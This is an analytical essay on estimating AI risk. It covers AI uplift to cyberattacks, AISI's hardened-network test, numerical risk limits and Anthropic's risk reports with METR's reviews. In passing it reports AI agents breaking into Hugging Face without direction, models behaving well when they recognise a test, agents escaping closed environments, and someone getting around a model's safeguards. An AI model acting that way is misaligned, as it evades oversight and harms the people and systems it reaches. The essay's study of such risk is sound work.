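The next table shows the ransomware scenario with the best AI of October 2025 and at *saturation*, when a model can reliably solve all the tasks in both tests. The values with AI come from the simulated experts, and the brackets show the 5th to 95th percentile range.

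| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Annual damage, by multiplying the rows | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |
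| Annual damage, by simulation | – | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The baseline of $102 million and the simulated $103 million are different kinds of figures, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of most likely values. The simulated figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, and when several uncertain numbers are multiplied, that peak lies well below the product of their separate peaks. Multiplying the most likely values in every column is crude, as Murray and colleagues point out, but it treats the columns alike. It suggests that AI raised the damage about two and a half times by October 2025, and would raise it nearly six times at saturation.

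Each of the simulation's 100,000 runs picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using the same expert for every factor keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, which widens the range of results. In October 2025 the top of that range was about 200 times the bottom. The probability of success was the least certain factor, with the top of its range 34 times the bottom, followed by the number of gangs. Experts gave ranges for the average damage, so even these figures may leave out a rare attack that costs far more than any before it.

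The best AI of the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, because language models were already good at writing personal messages and collecting information about the victim. The estimates were considerably higher still at saturation.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of such skilled attackers. That could be true, but part of the fall is probably an artefact. The study calculates the mean of a quantity from its lowest, most likely and highest values as

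mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

The researchers found that their simulated experts often gave narrow ranges, which can make the model show a decrease when the expert predicted an increase. Suppose a quantity's most likely value is 10 at baseline, with a range from 1 to 100 and a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range from 5 to 20, the mean drops to 12.2, about half the baseline mean.

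The study also calculated how much of the uplift comes from each factor. Since the factors multiply, a factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the factors. With the most likely values for October 2025, the shares in the ransomware scenario are roughly 59% for the probability of success, 20% for the number of gangs, 13% for the damage and 8% for the attempts. The study's own shares differ because it uses means. No factor contributed most in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts did not contribute most in any. Among the attack steps, AI helped most with getting into systems, running the attackers' programs and doing the final damage.

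Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI lets attackers move from smaller to larger victims. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign that it does. For power companies, the number of attackers grew faster for large targets, but successful attacks grew faster for small ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help set priorities, for example by showing defenders which steps AI makes easier. For eight of the nine scenarios, those priorities depend on estimates from simulated experts. If the simulated experts underestimate quantities in every scenario, as they seem to in the ransomware one, the networks will give too low a rank to attacks that spread through sheer volume.

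### A harder test in December 2026

A year later, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that bears on these estimates. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

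Some of the simulated experts' reasoning now looks doubtful. They held that AI, however capable, could do little against a well-divided network, and they put the chance of moving through a victim's network at 71% at saturation, up from 65%. Zero Energy was divided into three separate parts, and the two models got through every time. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a setup error let the models reach protected internal systems directly, so the test is weaker evidence that AI can get through a divided network. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version.

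The estimate for attempts has a bigger problem. In the baseline, people's time limits a gang to a few attacks a week, and AI would probably remove that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a gang with $1 million, the sum in SaferAI's scenario, could pay for nearly 6,000 runs. The simulated experts' most likely figure at saturation was 250 attempts a year. The 6,000 figure isn't a forecast, because gangs would still have to find victims, avoid the police and collect the money.

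There are also good reasons not to estimate damage from this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and the institute didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations not to take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened company. According to Engadget, the same agency advised them to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, which would include SaferAI's December 2025 study.

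The study assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI, so its estimates could be too high if safeguards block some attackers. If only three gangs in ten could get that access, the crude estimate at saturation would fall from $590 million to about $250 million (0.3 × 590 + 0.7 × 102). The assumption may soon become more realistic. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models with comparable skills could appear in 2027. Anyone could download such models and remove their safeguards.

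### When a test has no harder tasks left

SaferAI wanted indicators that AI models were still far from mastering. Scores on Cybench had already risen from about 20% to 55% during 2025. Once a model solves the hardest task, the network cannot assign it a higher value. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both solve everything in the two tests, the network assigns them the same risk, even though one failed every run on Zero Energy and the other never failed.

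A saturated network might still provide a lower limit, since a stronger model should do at least as much damage as one that only just masters the tests. This holds only if the estimates rise with task difficulty, which the simulated experts' estimates didn't always do, and if defenders don't adapt. The study leaves out defenders' response. If companies start to repair flaws within hours, as the British agency recommends, damage could fall even as models improve.

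The obvious remedy is a harder test, and several exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on one with 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so the test separates the two models and leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. Testers can also update an old test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench test but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

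However, experts would have to estimate every factor again for a new test's tasks, although the baseline and the structure of the Bayesian network would stay the same. For the ransomware scenario alone, nine experts would each make 50 estimates, or 450 per round. AI models beat AISI's previous, much easier test network in April 2026 and Zero Energy by December, so a panel that needs several months could finish just as its test becomes useless. Simulated experts are fast enough to keep up, which makes it most urgent to fix their tendency to estimate quantities too low.

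Cost may be a better indicator than success because it keeps changing after the success rate reaches 100%. The median run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and others that uses cost this way. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real incidents, looked for steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and measured how much cheaper AI makes those steps. SaferAI preferred probabilities because they apply to more kinds of risk.

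AI companies' own thresholds avoid the problem of saturation because they don't use a scale. OpenAI rates a model's hacking skill as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A company can use such a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to estimate how much risk those safeguards remove, because the threshold measures only capability.

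No independent team appears to have rebuilt SaferAI's nine models or compared their predictions with later losses. Such a comparison would be a fair test of the whole approach. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and annual losses don't change, somebody should review the model. But the ransomware estimate ranges from $9 million to $1.7 billion, so almost any result would be compatible with it.

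### Biological attacks and loss of control

SaferAI also intends its method for other large-scale risks, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI. In the closest published work on biological risks, experts estimated the probability of the outcome directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reach several levels of skill, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems.

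This is a fivefold uplift, but it is unclear whether the specialists expected more attempts or a higher success rate, which would call for different safeguards. A Bayesian network would estimate these separately. It would also need a baseline for each step, and biology has no equivalent of the court cases, surveys and payment records available for ransomware.

Loss of control fits the four factors worst. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no criminal had directed them to, so the number of attackers was zero and the product of the four factors was also zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with attacks that nobody has tried before, because uplift is measured against a baseline, which would be zero for these attacks. They say entirely new threats need a different approach.

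Some critics doubt that AI risks should be quantified at all. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is too unlike any past event for estimates of its probability to be justified enough for policy. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't require experts to name a single probability.

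Their objections are stronger for the last step of the scenario than for the early ones. A developer can measure how often its agents try to leave a test environment, how often they get out, and how long it takes anyone to notice. The developer also knows how much the agents ran, so a Bayesian network could use these measurements to estimate the early steps even if nobody can defend an estimate for the last one.

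## Can a regulator rely on these estimates?

Regulators often have to decide about an AI system before anyone can defend an estimate for every step of a scenario. How precise an estimate has to be depends on the limit they compare it with. The ranking company put the probability of large-scale wrongful rejection at 12.8%, with a range from 5% to 28%. Wherever in that range the true value lay, the tool would fail a legal limit of 1% and pass one of 50%, but the regulator couldn't tell whether it met a limit of 10%. The range of SaferAI's ransomware estimate was so wide that it would include most limits a regulator might plausibly choose.

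A regulator therefore needs a limit in the same units as the estimate, and a range that honestly reflects what the provider doesn't know. It also needs a method that would give a second team about the same result, and inputs that an inspector can trace to their sources. None of the five techniques fully meets all four needs:

| Technique | Repeatable method | Checkable inputs | Stated uncertainty | Comparison with a limit |
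|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Partly: teams use the same headings but may sort a risk differently | Yes: an inspector can test each reason for excluding a category | No: a list gives no hint of what it lacks | No: the number of risks is not an amount of risk |
| Incident database | Yes: anyone can repeat the search if the company notes its date and terms | Partly: the reports are public but often omit the cause | No: nobody knows how many harms went unrecorded | Only if the company also reports its exposure |
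| Scenario analysis | Partly: fixed prompts help, but teams imagine different things | Yes: an expert can dispute a single step | Partly: two teams' lists give a rough number of missed scenarios | Only if the team adds probabilities |
| Bayesian network | Partly: the same tables give the same answer, but analysts may draw different graphs | Yes: every arrow and number is visible | Partly: ranges cover the inputs but not missing variables | Yes for the probability, but severity needs its own estimate |
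| Influence diagram | Partly: analysts may also value a harm differently | Yes, if the company lists its own gains and the victims' losses separately | Partly: the same gap as in the network | Partly: whoever values the harm can change the result |

Nobody appears to have asked two teams to build Bayesian networks for the same AI system and then compared the results. A regulator could pay for such a test. If the teams' probability estimates differed by a factor of three, the regulator would be unwise to approve a system whose estimate was only just below the limit.

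A provider should also submit the records of its search for hazards, because an inspector can't tell from a network alone how many hazards are missing from it.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators faced the same problem in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, used event trees and fault trees to analyse two American plants and applied the results to about 100. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A summary for the public compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites.

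The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but said the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. There was little data on failures, and the study's team had handled human error and common-cause failures poorly. The reviewers also found the calculations very hard to follow. Even so, they recommended using the method more widely.

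In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the figure for overall risk reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. The study had listed small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk, so its ranking of dangers proved useful even though the commission no longer trusted its overall figure.

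The commission returned to quantified risk slowly. In 1986 it adopted numerical safety goals, including one that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden accidental death. In 1995 it decided to use probabilistic assessment more in all its work, as far as data and methods allowed, while keeping the older engineering rules. Under this "risk-informed" approach, a plant must have backup systems even if its calculated risk is low. An AI regulator could similarly require a second reader for low-ranked applications, whatever probability the company had calculated.

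### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators rely much more directly on a numerical limit, which in the United States is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

The regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the tolerable rate among them:

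(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000.

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

A manufacturer could not demonstrate such a rate by flying, because the 3/*n* rule would require three billion hours without the failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to reach that total. The manufacturer can instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if three hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The manufacturer can measure the rate for one system in a few thousand hours, and it gets more data because the same pumps and valves are used on many aircraft for decades.

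These estimates are weakest where they assume that failures are independent. In 1989 an engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. More than 100 people died.

AI companies have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model. Even in aviation, regulators don't ask manufacturers for the failure probability of software. They require stricter development and testing for software whose failure would be worse. The aviation limit is a good precedent for publicly setting a numerical limit, but it gives little reason to expect an AI company to prove that it meets a limit that small.

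### Should AI have numerical limits?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for numerical limits on risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). For example, a limit might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Such a limit applies directly to the harm, which is what the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold needs a further argument for why the capability is dangerous.

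Koessler and colleagues accept that risk is much harder to estimate reliably than capability, so they recommend using both risk limits and capability thresholds. Suppose a government decides that a model may raise the annual chance of a major attack on hospitals by at most 0.1 percentage points. Analysts estimate that a model able to break into a certain test network would exceed this limit. The company sets its capability threshold a little below that level, and its testers then only have to find out whether the model can break in. If the analysts were wrong, the threshold is wrong too, but an outsider can see how the company chose it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the risk limits, and that these limits should play a more direct role if estimates improve.

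One objection is that the estimates can look more precise than they are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use it to compare different kinds of risk. The comparison with meteorites had this problem.

Providers can also choose favourable assumptions. Under a 10% limit, the ranking company's 12.8% would be too high. But suppose it lowers the probability of skewed data from 0.30 to 0.25, lowers the probability that skewed data make the ranking biased from 0.6 to 0.5, and raises the probability of effective review from 0.5 to 0.6. All three values lie well within its own plausible ranges. The ranking is now biased with probability 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.20, and the probability of harm is

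0.20 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.096.

The tool passes, and an inspector would have trouble calling any of the three changes dishonest.

A provider can also choose its baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many AI companies report *marginal risk*, the increase in risk over a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If a limit allows each new model to add 10% to the risk of the one before, ten releases can raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level without any of them exceeding the limit.

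Expected loss also doesn't capture whether a tool violates people's rights. Suppose two tools each wrongly reject 200 qualified people a year. One spreads its mistakes evenly over all applicants, while the other makes all of them in one group. Only the second tool discriminates, even though the number of wrongful rejections is the same.

Regulators can partly address the objection about false precision by sorting risks into bands. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between these limits as far as is reasonably practicable. This middle band spans a factor of 100, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three will often still put the risk in the right band.

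The regulator can guard against favourable assumptions by setting pessimistic default values and letting a company replace them only with measurements. If the default for effective review were 0.3, the company would have a reason to measure how often its customers' recruiters read to the bottom of the list. Publishing the assumptions also helps, because a competitor or a union could then challenge them.

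For some rights, a comparison between groups works better than a total. In 1978 American enforcement agencies adopted the "four-fifths rule" for hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of discrimination. If an employer interviews 20% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, the ratio is 67%, so the employer would have to justify its procedure. A low ratio is a reason to start an inquiry but doesn't settle it, which seems about the right role for most AI estimates at present. But the rule works only for things that can be counted, and no similar ratio exists for dignity or free expression.

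### What AI companies do

Companies that develop the most capable models mostly rely on capability thresholds and written reports. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while Anthropic and OpenAI require stronger safeguards at each higher threshold. Companies often leave no safety margin in case tests underestimate a model's capabilities, although the EU's Code of Practice requires one.

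Anthropic also publishes a long risk report every few months. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), makes numbered claims and gives their likelihoods in words. One claim is that severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed throughout a model's behaviour. Of the four arguments for this claim, two make it "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely" that such misalignment was missed. Together they can support the stronger conclusion if they are independent, but several could fail at once if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this test awareness among the report's limitations. Because the likelihoods are given in words, it is hard to work out how much test awareness affects the conclusion.

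The ratings can also change quickly. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. None of the four main dangers covered was rated above "low". But Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies seldom explain how to combine separate risks into an overall judgement. If "low" meant a 1% chance for each of four independent dangers, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 4%.

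The August report also revealed a hazard that the February one had missed. For eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons had not worked on platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. An internal setting had switched off both the filters and the logs. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), about 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations there. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations and found no clear malicious use, but acknowledged that other unknown problems were now more likely.

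Ziosi and colleagues describe this kind of gap in how companies identify risks. Companies focus on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less systematic attention to how people get access to it and how it is set up. No test of the model's biological knowledge would have revealed the faulty setting. They also found that companies estimating risk have little guidance on how to turn test results into a level of risk, and little evidence on how well newer safeguards work.

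The company can also change its own limits. The August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust it. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the company with revealing alarming facts it could have withheld. Regulators have some reason to be careful about punishing such disclosures, because a company that expects punishment for every admission will probably disclose less.

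### An outside check on one threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. The August report said that Anthropic had not reached it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed the same part of the February report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if those employees had been a random sample and had all agreed, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed.

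METR got far more access for the August report, spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The disagreement was partly about how to report a number close to a limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public version left out that caveat, which is the one a regulator would most need to know. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's own best guess for October was about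 two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. Estimates this uncertain can't settle whether the company has crossed a limit of two.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason not to publish the details, but it applies much less to sharing them with an authority that can keep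 them confidential.

METR also depends on the companies for access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but gets free use of the companies' models. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the assessment, who declined it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's updated rules would require that person to step aside.

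Reviews differ in their terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot. Common assessments like this one are probably more useful to a regulator than separate reviews, because the companies can't each choose their own method.

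### Who could check the estimates?

The EU's AI Office could use its new powers to see the kind of evidence that METR had to leave out. But neither the Office nor any American state appears to have published an assessment of the quality of the risk reports companies have filed. METR's reviews are some of the best evidence available, but they cover only a few companies that agreed to take part.

The ranking company will get less scrutiny. The AI Act assigns some checks to *notified bodies*, organisations that governments authorise to examine products before sale, but mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. A provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own compliance. The first outsider to read the ranking company's risk file may well be an official following up a complaint, months or years after the tool began rejecting people.

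The US government has already held back models without any published limit to judge them against. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 after Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stopped the model from searching for security flaws. Later that month it asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, was glad the government was acting but noted that it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. A demonstrated way around a safeguard is easy to check, but without a standard, a company can't know beforehand what it has to show, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats competitors alike.

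Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

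Under these terms, the companies hire their own auditors. Ziosi and colleagues describe the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses and pays its assessor, sets the scope and can block publication. They list proposed remedies: paying auditors from a common fund, having a regulator manage a list of auditors and rotate them, and giving auditors a legal right to publish critical findings. Auditors also need access to more than a model's outputs, since tests of outputs alone tend to miss risks.

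The planned controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor can test such a control directly by letting an agent try 1,000 times to leave its closed environment. Even if it never gets out, the escape rate could still be as high as 30 in 10,000 similar attempts under the 3/*n* rule.
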